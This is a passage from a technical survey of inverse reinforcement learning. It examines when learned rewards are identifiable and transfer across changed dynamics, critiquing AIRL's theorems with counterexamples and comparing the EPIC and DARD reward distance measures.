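Step 3 is correct in a deterministic process, where each action has a single successor. When outcomes are random, step 2 shows only that the averages agree. The toss-or-hold process is decomposable, because from every state a toss can lead to A or C and holding leads to B. Let Φ be 1 in A, 0 in B and −1 in C. Its expected value at the next state is 0 for both actions, so step 2 holds, yet the formula in step 1 turns a reward of 1 at A into a reward of 1 at C.

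The rank test in the previous section could not separate these two rewards. If the dynamics change so that tossing always leads to A and holding always leads to C, tossing is optimal under the first reward and holding is optimal under the second. Theorem 5.1 is therefore false for stochastic dynamics, and its condition should have been the rank test.

If the true reward is 1 at A, the demonstrator tosses 61% of the time, and AIRL would split that reward evenly between A and C. A perfectly trained discriminator has f = log 0.61 for a toss, whether it leads to A or to C. This forces h(A) = h(C), and the same algebra as before gives a reward g that is 0.5 higher in A and C than in B.

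The true reward and value function would make the discriminator worse. They give f = −0.04 for a toss that leads to A and −0.94 for one that leads to C. The average is log 0.61, as it should be, but the discriminator classifies single transitions. It would tend to attribute lucky tosses to the demonstrator and unlucky ones to the policy, although both face the same odds. Fu and colleagues note that f is only a one-sample estimate of the advantage in a stochastic environment, and these errors result from using it.

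After the dynamics change, a soft-optimal agent tosses 71% of the time under the true reward and 50% of the time under the reward AIRL learned.

AIRL isn't guaranteed to find the reward even when the process passes the rank test. If the demonstrator can also walk to A with certainty, the reward becomes identifiable. But a toss that reaches A and a walk to A begin and end in the same states, so f is the same for both. The demonstrator walks 49% of the time and tosses 31% of the time, so f can't equal the log probabilities of both actions.

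The success on random MDPs is consistent with this. With 16 states and 4 actions, the matrix in the rank test has 48 rows and needs a rank of only 15, which random transition probabilities almost always provide. The toss-or-hold ambiguity comes from a symmetry that random dynamics are unlikely to have.

### Must a robust reward depend only on the state?

Theorem 5.2 is meant to show that the restriction to states is also necessary. Its claim is that if the true reward is state-only, and a reward r'(s,a,s') leads to the same policy as the true one under all dynamics, then r' must be state-only too.

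In the proof's example, action a leads from state S to A, action b leads from S to B, and the agent returns to S from either. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. Ignoring discounting, shaping with a potential equal to this reward moves the reward to the choice in S, giving 1 for a and −1 for b. The proof then swaps the destinations, so that a leads to B and b leads to A.

| Reward | What it pays for | Choice in S after the swap |
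|---|---|---|
| True reward | +1 for being in A, −1 for being in B | b (correct) |
| Shaped, as a function of state and action | +1 for a in S, −1 for b in S | a (wrong) |
| Shaped, as a function of the whole transition | +1 for going from S to A, −1 for going from S to B | b (correct) |

Fu and colleagues consider only the first two rows. The third, a shaped transition reward, is a counterexample to their theorem as stated. It depends on the successor state, yet potential shaping preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, as they say when they introduce shaping.

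The theorem does hold for rewards of the form r'(s,a). The proof uses dynamics under which all actions in s have the same effect. These actions are equally good under a state-only true reward, so they must be equally good under r'. Since their futures are identical, their immediate rewards must be equal, so r'(s,a) can't depend on a.

So a robust reward may depend on the successor state, as long as it does so through potential shaping. The state-action reward is fragile because it is set in advance, based on where the action used to lead.

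### Maximum likelihood and the case for states

In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) make a more practical case for state-only rewards. A preference over states has fewer dimensions than a preference over states and actions, and they expect its estimate to be less sensitive to the dynamics behind the demonstrations. They mention healthcare and autonomous driving, where the learner may face different dynamics from the expert and copying the expert's actions could go badly. A learner can also estimate a state-only reward from recordings that show which states the expert visited but not which actions she took.

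Their method has no discriminator. It looks for the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions most likely, assuming that she is soft-optimal. Solving the whole decision problem for each candidate reward would be slow, so the algorithm alternates between two small steps:

1. Improve the policy a little for the current reward.
2. Change the reward parameters in the direction that raises the return of the demonstrator's trajectories relative to the policy's.

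If the reward is a table with one number per state, step 2 raises the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more than the policy does and lowers the reward of states that she visits less. Early visits count more because of discounting.

Zeng and colleagues prove that after K rounds, the average gap between the current policy's log probabilities and those of the soft-optimal policy is at most of order 1/√K. The same bound applies to the average squared gradient of the likelihood. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, so the algorithm approaches the best possible fit.

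However, there may be more than one best fit. In the toss-or-hold example, every policy visits A and C equally often after the start, so step 2 always changes r(A) and r(C) by the same amount. If both start at 0, they stay equal, and if r(A) starts 5 higher than r(C), it ends 5 higher. The programmer's choice of starting values therefore determines which of the equally good fits the procedure returns.

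In their transfer test, Zeng and colleagues learned rewards from a healthy ant and used them to train a disabled one. Their state-only method scored 187.69, compared with 320.15 for the true reward. Another state-only method, f-IRL, scored 156.45, and IQ-Learn, which derives its reward from a learned soft Q-function, scored −1.04. They list AIRL at 130.3, the same figure as in 2017, so they probably did not rerun it. When they trained their method directly in the disabled ant's environment on recordings of the healthy ant, it scored 221.51.

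These results suggest that state-only rewards can transfer, but they are weaker evidence for restricting the reward to states than the 2017 comparison is. Zeng and colleagues did not test a state-action version of their method on the disabled ant, and IQ-Learn differs from that method in more than its inputs.

They did compare the two versions on imitation without transfer, using a single expert trajectory:

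| Task | State-only | State and action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The largest loss from leaving out the action is about 6%, on the ant. On Half-Cheetah, where AIRL had lost half its score, the state-only version now does better. The earlier loss therefore doesn't seem inherent to state-only rewards. One possible cause is that Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g in their continuous tasks, which gives a state-only reward little flexibility.

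### Re-examinations of AIRL

Several later papers reported that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute much of this to the algorithm that trains the policy. They compared PPO, which learns only from fresh data, with SAC, which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus. SAC imitated the expert better, but the rewards learned with it transferred badly. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best in all five transfer tasks, three with mazes and two with ants, and came close to training on the true reward.

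This result is useful in practice, but the explanation for it is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues derive an extra term in the reward learned with SAC. The term depends on the demonstrator's policy and so ties the reward to the old dynamics. It appears because they assume that the demonstrator maximises return without an entropy bonus, while the learner includes one. If both include the same bonus, as in the original derivation of AIRL, the term cancels.

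They also propose replacing decomposability with a rank condition. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states, averaged over the demonstrator's actions, and let I be the identity matrix. With n states, the condition is that P − I has rank n − 1.

The toss-or-hold process also meets this condition. All three rows of P are the same, so P − I has rank 2, but A and C remain indistinguishable. A simpler counterexample has a single action, which moves the agent from A to B, B to C and C back to A. Here too P − I has rank 2, but the demonstrator never has a choice, so her behaviour is consistent with every reward.

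The mistake is averaging over actions. A policy reveals a reward only through comparisons between actions, and averaging removes those comparisons. The condition isn't necessary either. Suppose A and C are absorbing, and from B the agent can go to A, stay, or go to C, with each action certain to succeed. If the demonstrator takes each action a third of the time, P − I has rank 1, but her choices show that all three states have the same value, which determines the state-only reward up to a constant.

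Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on the same condition. They prove that a large random transition matrix satisfies it with high probability, and confirm this in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. They conclude that AIRL's difficulties come from the variance of the training algorithm and not from AIRL itself, but this doesn't follow, because the condition does not guarantee that the reward is identifiable. Their variance calculation also relies on correcting for old data with weights that standard SAC does not use.

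The mazes and ants in all these experiments have essentially deterministic physics. Good results there are consistent with the theorem that Fu and colleagues proved for deterministic processes, but they can't show how AIRL performs when transitions are random.

### When the true reward depends on more than the state

Every guarantee so far assumes the demonstrator cares only about states. If she doesn't, a state-only learner can go wrong, and there may or may not be any sign of the error.

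The demonstrator from the end of the previous section enjoys holding for its own sake, but a state-only reward of 1.11 at B fits her behaviour perfectly, so neither the likelihood nor the discriminator would reveal a problem. If the effects of the actions were swapped, so that tossing led to B and holding led to A or C, she would still hold 73% of the time, but an agent with the learned reward would toss 73% of the time.

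Suppose a cyclist always takes the flat road around a hill. She may dislike the effort of pedalling uphill, but a learner whose reward can depend only on location will conclude that she dislikes being on the hill. Both explanations predict her current route equally well, but only the first predicts that she might ride over the hill if she bought an electric bike.

Sometimes the data do show that a state-only reward fits poorly. No state-only reward exactly reproduces the choices of the demonstrator who holds 73% of the time in A and 60% elsewhere. If she starts in B, the maximum-likelihood reward makes the agent hold 62% of the time in every state. Comparing predicted and observed choices state by state reveals the error in A. In AIRL, a discriminator that still beats chance after long training can indicate the same problem, though a poorly trained policy has the same effect.

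If the reward depends on outcomes, giving the learner more inputs may not help. A demonstrator with reward R₁ also holds 73% of the time, and AIRL would learn a state-only reward that is 1.11 higher in B than in A and C. If the coin is later rigged to always land on A, R₁ gives 2 per step for tossing and 1 for holding, but the learned reward still favours holding. A transition reward could express the gamble, but learning it would require returns or comparisons of outcomes instead of demonstrations.

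If the reward depends on actions, we can add a variable such as tiredness to the state, as in the example of the lift and the stairs, and keep the reward state-only. We can also let g depend on the action. It can then fit the demonstrator's preferences, but it can also become entangled with the advantage again.

The open-source Python library imitation includes AIRL. The example in its documentation, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, uses a reward network with a built-in shaping term and separate switches for the current state, the action and the next state. The first two are on by default, so a user who wants the state-only version of AIRL has to turn the action off. The documentation also requires a stochastic expert. This makes sense because f has to match log π(a|s), which is minus infinity for an action that the expert never takes.

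## Using a learned reward under different dynamics

People often learn a reward in one environment to use it in another. Skalse and colleagues mention the common case of learning in a simulation whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's. A copied policy may fail after such a change, whereas a reward is supposed to carry over, since the agent can work out a new policy from it. However, an ambiguity in the reward that has no effect in the simulation can determine what the agent does outside it.

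### A worn coin

Suppose the coin in the toss-or-hold example wears down, so that a toss now leads to A with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1. Under R₁, which gives +2 for a toss to A and −2 for a toss to C, the average reward for a toss rises from 0 to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Under R₂, which gives 0 for both, it stays at 0. Holding gives 1 under both rewards, as before. The best policy under R₁ is now to toss forever, which is worth 16, but under R₂ it is still to hold. If R₁ is the true reward and the learner settled on R₂, the agent earns 10 instead of 16.

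Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. Let τ₁ be the training dynamics, τ₂ the new dynamics and R the true reward, and choose any number L(s,a) for each state-action pair. Then there is a redistribution R' of R under τ₁ whose average under τ₂ is L(s,a) at every pair where the two dynamics differ.

1. Take a pair (s,a) at which they differ. The n unknown rewards R'(s,a,s') must satisfy two equations: their average under τ₁ must equal the average of R, and their average under τ₂ must equal L(s,a).
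2. Two linear equations can contradict each other only if the coefficients of one are a multiple of the coefficients of the other. Here the coefficients are probabilities, which add up to 1 in both equations, so a multiple would have to be an exact copy. But the two distributions differ.
3. A solution therefore exists, and each pair can be solved separately.

For example, suppose we want a toss to have an average reward of 0 with the fair coin and 100 with the worn coin. Then x_A/2 + x_C/2 = 0 and 0.9x_A + 0.1x_C = 100, so the reward is +125 at A and −125 at C. A demonstrator with this reward would have behaved exactly like one with R₂ as long as the coin was fair.

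The theorem applies to all data that can be computed from a Q-function, including the choices of all three kinds of demonstrator and the regret labels discussed earlier. If the dynamics change at every state-action pair, such data do not restrict the average rewards in the new environment.

However, the theorem allows rewards of any size. If all rewards lie between −M and M, two rewards with the same average in training can differ in their new averages by at most

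2M · Σ_s' |τ₂(s'|s,a) − τ₁(s'|s,a)|

With M = 2, this limit is 3.2 for the worn coin. R₁ and its mirror image, which gives −2 at A and +2 at C, reach it, because their averages of 1.6 and −1.6 differ by 3.2. If the coin only wears down to 0.51, the limit falls to 0.08, and an average of 100 would require rewards of ±5,000. A small error in a simulator therefore does limited damage if the learner has good reason to rule out enormous rewards.

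The problem affects transitions that were impossible in training too. Suppose a delivery robot learns its reward in a building where the lift always works. Its training data contain no information about how bad it is to press the button and stay on the same floor, so the learned reward for that transition depends entirely on how the algorithm assigns rewards to transitions missing from the data.

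Returns and noisy comparisons of trajectories avoid the problem with the coin, because they determine the reward of every reachable transition up to potential shaping. A reward learned from them works with a coin of any bias. It can still fail in the building with the broken lift, since nobody compared trajectories in which the lift failed.

### Shaping that was averaged too early

A state-action reward has no split between successor states to get wrong, but averaged shaping causes a similar problem. Suppose tossing has a true reward of 0.1 in every state and holding has a reward of 0, so that the agent should always toss. The learner watches a noisy demonstrator with the fair coin and arrives at a reward that differs from the true one by averaged shaping with Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = Φ(C) = 0:

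| | Toss | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, in every state | 0.1 | 0 |
| Learned reward, in B or C | 0.55 | 0 |
| Learned reward, in A | −0.45 | −1 |

With the fair coin, the bonus of 0.45 for each toss cancels the expected penalty for landing in A, as before. With the worn coin, this penalty rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the bonus stays at 0.45. The bonus is now 0.36 too small, so each toss looks 0.26 worse than holding when it is really 0.1 better. The agent holds forever and loses a return of 1.

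If the learner had kept the shaping in transition form, the agent would receive 0.9 on arriving in A instead of 0.45 for each toss. The average bonus would then rise to 0.81 by itself when the coin changed. In general, averaging under the old dynamics causes an error of

γ(E₁[Φ(S')|s,a] − E₂[Φ(S')|s,a])

each time the agent takes action a in state s, where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under the old and new dynamics.

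These errors are less arbitrary than those from redistribution, because the same potential Φ determines all of them. If the coin wears down everywhere, the reward for every toss is too low by the same amount, whereas a redistribution could make tossing look good in A and terrible in B.

Even the transition form is safe only while the discount factor stays the same. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the term 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) equals the proper shaping term for the new discount factor, 0.5Φ(s') − Φ(s), plus 0.4Φ(s'). The extra 0.4Φ(s') is a real reward of 0.4 for each arrival in A.

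### What the learner has to recover

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact condition for when all the state-action rewards that fit a soft-optimal demonstrator lead to the same behaviour under all dynamics close to those of her environment, with or without safety constraints. This happens if and only if all these rewards equal the true reward up to a constant. A single demonstrator leaves n dimensions of averaged shaping undetermined, and the constants account for only one of them. An unrestricted state-action reward learned from one demonstrator therefore never has this guarantee unless there is only one state.

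The proof uses two artificial environments. In one, the first action leaves the state unchanged and the second moves one step along a chain of states. In the other, the actions swap roles. Only constants count as averaged shaping in both. Mixing a little of each environment into the original dynamics gives two environments that have the same property and are arbitrarily close to the original, so limiting the guarantee to tiny changes in the dynamics does not help.

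According to the paper, its theorem does not carry over directly to transition rewards. A different argument covers both domains if each state has at least two actions and there are no safety constraints. Let D be the learned transition reward minus the true one, and suppose both rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy under all dynamics near τ₀.

1. For each of these dynamics there is a potential Φ with E[D(s,a,S')] = γE[Φ(S')|s,a] − Φ(s) for all pairs. So far, Φ may depend on the dynamics.
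2. Change the transition probabilities of a single pair (s₀,a₀). This cannot change Φ, because the equations for the other pairs already determine it. To see this, take any policy that avoids a₀ in s₀. Its equations are the Bellman equations for the reward D, with −Φ as the value function, and they have only one solution.
3. The average of D(s₀,a₀,S') − γΦ(S') + Φ(s₀) is therefore zero for every distribution near the original one. This is possible only if the expression is zero for each successor state, so D(s₀,a₀,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s₀).
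4. Setting s' = s₀ in this equation gives Φ(s₀), and the other successor states give the rest of Φ. So D alone determines Φ, which must be the same for all the dynamics and all the pairs.

Hence D is potential shaping. A transition reward transfers exactly to all nearby dynamics if and only if the learner has recovered it up to potential shaping. If D depends only on the state and the action, γΦ(s') must be the same for every s', so Φ and D are constant, which is the condition for state-action rewards. That condition looks stricter only because a function of state and action cannot express harmless shaping with a non-constant Φ.

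Constraints can change as well as dynamics. Suppose we don't know about a town's speed limit and watch someone drive through at 50 km/h. We might conclude that she dislikes driving faster, and wrongly expect her to drive at the same speed on a motorway. The paper on constrained inverse reinforcement learning tested a case of this kind in a grid of 36 cells, where a move succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise ended in a random neighbouring cell. Two cells had a reward of 0.5, and the demonstrator could spend at most 2% of her discounted time in each of two restricted areas.

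The learners knew her exact behaviour, and their rewards were tested with the limits lifted. A learner who knew about the limits and allowed a separate reward for each cell lost 0.0017 per step on average, after discounting. When this learner could assign rewards only to the 20 cells on the boundary, which made the reward identifiable, the loss was almost zero. Learners who ignored the limits lost 0.29 with rewards only on the boundary and 0.59 with a separate reward for each cell, because their rewards included the effect of the limits.

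### Demonstrators in several environments

Restricting the reward is one way to make it identifiable. Another is to watch demonstrators who share a reward but act under different dynamics. Amin and Singh introduced this idea for state-only rewards and let the learner choose the environments. Rolland and colleagues summarise their result as recovery up to a constant shift. (With demonstrators who are exactly optimal, the learner also needs some convention for the scale.)

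For state-action rewards, Cao and colleagues proved that two soft-optimal demonstrators are enough if their environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that no reward function can be averaged shaping in both environments unless at least one of the potentials is constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is hard to verify as stated, and turn it into a rank test:

1. Each demonstrator k gives a formula for the common reward, r(s,a) = α log π_k(a|s) + v_k(s) − γ_k E_k[v_k(S')|s,a], with an unknown value function v_k.
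2. Setting the two formulas equal gives nm linear equations for the 2n unknown values in v₁ and v₂.
3. At least one degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward only adds constants to v₁ and v₂.
4. The reward is therefore determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1.

With three demonstrators, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

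In the toss-or-hold example, suppose we watch one demonstrator with the fair coin and another with the worn one. The rank would have to be 5 but is only 4. A potential stays hidden in both environments if the change of coin alters the expected potential of the next state equally for both actions. Holding leads to B with either coin, so its expected potential does not change. The expected potential for tossing changes by 0.4 × (Φ(A) − Φ(C)), so the potential stays hidden only if Φ(A) = Φ(C). The second demonstrator thus rules out a difference in potential between A and C, but Φ(B) can still be anything. We can't tell whether the demonstrators enjoy holding or enjoy being in B, because holding always leads to B.

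A third environment settles this if its coin is fair but holding slips and leads to A 10% of the time. A hidden potential must then also satisfy Φ(A) = Φ(B), so it is constant. A second environment can be enough without a third if its dynamics depend on the state. For instance, the coin could be worn only in A and holding could slip only in B.

But we don't need the third environment if we only want to use the reward with other coins. Holding always leads to B and tossing never does, whatever the bias, so any reward that fits both demonstrators gives the right policy for every coin, even though the rank test fails. Rolland and colleagues make the general point that transfer to a particular environment can require less than full identification. It requires that every reward change that is averaged shaping in all the training environments is also averaged shaping in the new one.

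### How many environments a transition reward needs

Behaviour with two coins is also enough to reveal how a transition reward is split between A and C. A soft-optimal demonstrator with reward R₁ and α = 1 tosses the fair coin 27% of the time and the worn one 65% of the time. If her reward were R₂, she would toss 27% of the time with either coin.

Leaving aside impossible transitions, shaping is the only ambiguity that remains. Holding has the same effect in both environments, so its rewards require the hidden potential to be the same in both. Any remaining change to the rewards for tossing must then average zero with both the fair coin and the worn coin, which is possible only if the change is zero at A and at C. The reward therefore transfers to a coin of any bias.

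More complicated processes need more environments. Suppose first that a learner knows the Q-function in each environment. From each Q-function, the learner can compute the average reward for every pair (s,a), which gives one linear equation in the n unknown rewards R(s,a,s'). These equations have a unique solution if and only if the vectors of transition probabilities for (s,a) span all n dimensions, which takes at least n environments. If this condition holds for every pair, the learner recovers the whole reward function, with no ambiguity from shaping.

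A learner who knows only the policies needs the same condition. If the lists don't span all dimensions for some pair, one can change the rewards for that pair by amounts that average to zero in every environment. Such a change isn't shaping, and it wouldn't alter any demonstrator's behaviour.

But the condition is no longer sufficient, since policies do not reveal a constant added to all rewards in one environment. Suppose the first environment has the fair coin and reliable holding, and the second has the worn coin and holding that slips to A 10% of the time. Add 1.25 to the reward for a toss to A, subtract 1.25 for a toss to C, and add 10 for holding and slipping to A. This leaves the average reward for both actions unchanged in the first environment and raises it by 1 in the second, so neither demonstrator changes her behaviour. With the worn coin and reliable holding, however, the average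 rises by 1 for tossing and stays the same for holding. The same construction works with n environments whose lists of probabilities span all dimensions, because one can then choose a different average change for each environment.

Counting gives a lower bound. A transition reward has n²m entries, of which shaping leaves n undetermined, and each policy provides n(m − 1) numbers. The number of environments must therefore be at least

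(n²m − n) / (n(m − 1)) = n + (n − 1)/(m − 1)

The bound is 5 environments for three states and two actions, and 133 for 100 states and four actions. It is high because it includes transitions that rarely occur. If every action has the same two possible outcomes in all environments, and only their probabilities vary, the bound for four actions falls to three environments. Some finite number is always enough, because the proof above shows that only shaping remains hidden under all dynamics near τ₀, and each useful environment removes at least one of finitely many dimensions.

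It can be difficult to find several environments in which the demonstrator has the same goals but the dynamics differ in suitable ways. Asking people to compare outcomes in a single environment is often an easier way to learn how the reward is split.

### When the demonstrations are finite

Nearly all pairs of environments pass the rank test for state-action rewards. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. found that randomly generated pairs always passed, and the 2023 paper on constrained inverse reinforcement learning proves that every failing pair has passing pairs arbitrarily close to it. But if a tiny change in the dynamics is enough to pass the test, the demonstrators' behaviour may differ too little for a finite dataset to show it.

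*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) illustrates this with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that the first action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

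Suppose the learner gets the reward backwards and assigns −1 to state 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the demonstrator picks each action half the time under either reward. In the second, actions have almost no effect. With β = 0.01, the demonstrator picks the first action in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, and the backwards reward predicts about 50.2%. Separating the two predictions by two standard errors would take roughly 50,000 observed choices in that state. Yet the two environments pass the rank test for every β above zero.

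Now put the agent in an environment where its actions matter. In state 0, one action stays there and the other leads to state 1, which the agent can never leave. An agent with the true reward moves to state 1 with probability 79% at each step, while an agent with the backwards reward does so with probability 4%. If the two starting states are equally likely, the second agent loses about 4.81 of a possible 16.2, counting the entropy bonus. (The printed formula for the new dynamics places the choice in state 1 instead, which would give a loss of only about 1.1, so it is probably a misprint.)

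Both rewards in this example depend only on the state, but that restriction did not help us infer them. Neither demonstrator had any real influence over where she went, so her behaviour revealed little about where she wanted to go.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring how different two environments are by the principal angles between their sets of averaged shaping terms. Each set is an n-dimensional subspace of the nm-dimensional space of state-action rewards. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero here, since both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, is zero exactly when the environments fail the rank test.

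A navigator can find a ship's position from the bearings of two lighthouses. If the bearings cross at a right angle, small errors hardly matter, but if they are nearly parallel, the ship could be anywhere along a long, thin strip. In the same way, each demonstrator confines the learned reward to a band around the rewards that fit her exactly, and the two bands overlap in a region that becomes longer as θ₂ shrinks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if both demonstrators are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then in any environment with the same states and actions the loss is at most

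ε / (c · sin²(θ₂/2))

where c depends on the process, the entropy bonus and the set of rewards considered.

In the two-state example, θ₂ is about 0.4 degrees for β = 0.01, and 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 100,000. At the largest possible value, β = 0.75, the angle is about 36 degrees and the factor is about 11. The number of demonstrations in the guarantee grows as 1/ε². If a small angle is halved, ε must be four times smaller, which requires sixteen times as many demonstrations.

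A second theorem shows that, with a single demonstrator, the loss in a new environment is at most of the order of ε + D² sin²(θ_max). Here D is the largest distance between two rewards that the learner considers, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, which is small when the transition probabilities are similar. The result is compatible with the earlier theorem that one demonstrator is never enough for exact transfer, because it allows a small loss and assumes bounded rewards. A learner with only one training environment should therefore pick one that resembles the environment where the reward will be used, but if the reward has to work anywhere, the training environments should differ from each other as much as possible.

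The constants are so large that these bounds are useless as numerical estimates. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with two actions, γ = 0.9, α = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, one factor in the bound is 2¹² × e²⁰, or about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that they describe the worst case. They find a much weaker dependence on the horizon when a bonus based on Tsallis entropy replaces the usual one.

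The angle θ₂ can also understate how useful environments are. It is zero for the fair and the worn coin, even though a reward learned from both transfers perfectly to every other coin. With more than two demonstrators, the guarantee uses the best pair. But in the toss-or-hold example with the fair coin, the worn coin and slippery holding, every pair has θ₂ = 0, even though the three environments together determine the reward up to a constant.

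Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the main prediction in a grid world with wind. Their algorithm adjusts the reward much as Zeng and colleagues' method does, but adds up the differences in visits from both environments. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, each of which pushed the agent an extra cell with a probability between 1% and 100%. They used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations and repeated each experiment ten times. They then trained agents on the learned rewards in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid with shuffled actions.

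Stronger wind pushed the demonstrators off course but, as the theory predicts, made their preferences easier to infer. It made θ₂ larger, brought the learned reward closer to the true one and reduced the loss in both new environments. The shuffled actions are the harder test, because an agent that just copied the demonstrators' moves would go in the wrong direction.

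## Measuring how far a learned reward is from a reference reward

In the wind experiment, stronger wind brought the learned reward closer to the true one. That claim needs a measure of distance between rewards, and subtracting one reward table from the other is a bad way to get it. In the toss-or-hold example, suppose the reward pays 1 for holding and 0 for tossing. Shaping it with a potential of −10 in B gives a reward that ranks all policies in the same order, yet as tables of six numbers the two rewards are 16.2 apart (the square root of the summed squared differences). Multiplying the original reward by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two tables that are only 0.035 apart but rank all policies in opposite orders.

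Researchers have usually trained a policy on the learned reward and scored that policy with the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this can mislead in both directions. A low score may come from the training algorithm rather than the learned reward. A high score can hide an error in the learned reward. For example, a user may prefer A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, but if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C instead of B.

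The alternative is to compare the rewards themselves after removing the differences that don't matter:

1. Replace each reward by a standard representative of its invariance class, so that equivalent rewards become identical.
2. Divide each representative by its size, so that R and 2R become identical too.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The three measures below differ mainly in the first step. All are pseudometrics, meaning they behave like ordinary distances except that two different rewards can be at distance zero.

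### EPIC: removing shaping without the dynamics

Gleave and colleagues call their measure EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its standard representative is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

The user chooses one distribution for the states S and S' and another for the action A, and draws all three independently. The transition probabilities do not appear. To see that shaping disappears, let Φ̄ be the average potential under the chosen state distribution, and add up what shaping contributes to each term:

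1. R(s,a,s') gains γΦ(s') − Φ(s).
2. γR(s',A,S') gains γ(γΦ̄ − Φ(s')) on average.
3. −R(s,A,S') gains −γΦ̄ + Φ(s).
4. −γR(S,A,S') gains −γ(γΦ̄ − Φ̄).

The sum is zero. EPIC then draws transitions from a third distribution, the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two representatives. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect anticorrelation. Correlation does not depend on scale, so computing this distance covers steps 2 and 3 of the recipe.

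Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward R, it loses at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ is the size of R, and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the two policies make. The bound holds under any dynamics, as long as the coverage distribution includes those transitions.

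They tested EPIC in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used for AIRL, learning rewards in one maze and then moving the wall. The table gives distances from the true reward, computed in the original maze, and the mean true return of new policies trained on each reward over nine runs:

| Reward | EPIC, random actions | EPIC, random and expert actions | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
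|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Small distances go with good returns in both mazes, except in the last row. The AIRL rewards failed even in the original maze, although the policies AIRL trained alongside them scored about −5 there. This fits the earlier observation that adversarial training tends to produce rewards that work only near the latest policy.

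The researchers designed the Mirage reward to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions rarely lead there, so the distance in the first column barely reflects this difference. A mixture of random and expert actions gets around the wall often enough to reveal it. A distance based on samples is therefore reliable only if the samples include enough of the transitions where the rewards differ.

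### DARD: staying close to possible transitions

Because EPIC draws s and s' independently, it includes transitions that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward has never encountered such a transition and may assign it any number. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) therefore uses a model of the dynamics to choose the transitions:

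C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')]

S' is now a successor of s, and S'' is a successor of s'. The potentials cancel as before, and the last step is again to compute the correlation. Only the last term can still involve impossible transitions, because S'' may not be a possible successor of S'.

Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. In a navigation task with bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. Policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward without noise.

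The clearest result for learned rewards comes from a simulated robot arm, where a reward learned from labels led to a return of 82.3 and one learned from comparisons led to 32.8. On transitions from random actions, DARD correctly gave the first reward the smaller distance (0.050 against 0.064), but EPIC gave it the larger one (0.182 against 0.165). DARD did badly in the maze, where its distance for a reward learned from labels was 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. Neighbouring transitions in the maze have almost the same reward, so small errors in the learned reward dominate the correlation. Making each time step five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

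Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a bound on the loss of return for DARD. DARD also removes only differences in shaping and scale. It uses a model of the dynamics to determine which transitions enter the averages, but it still keeps the reward for a toss that reaches A separate from the reward for a toss that reaches C.

### STARC: removing redistribution as well

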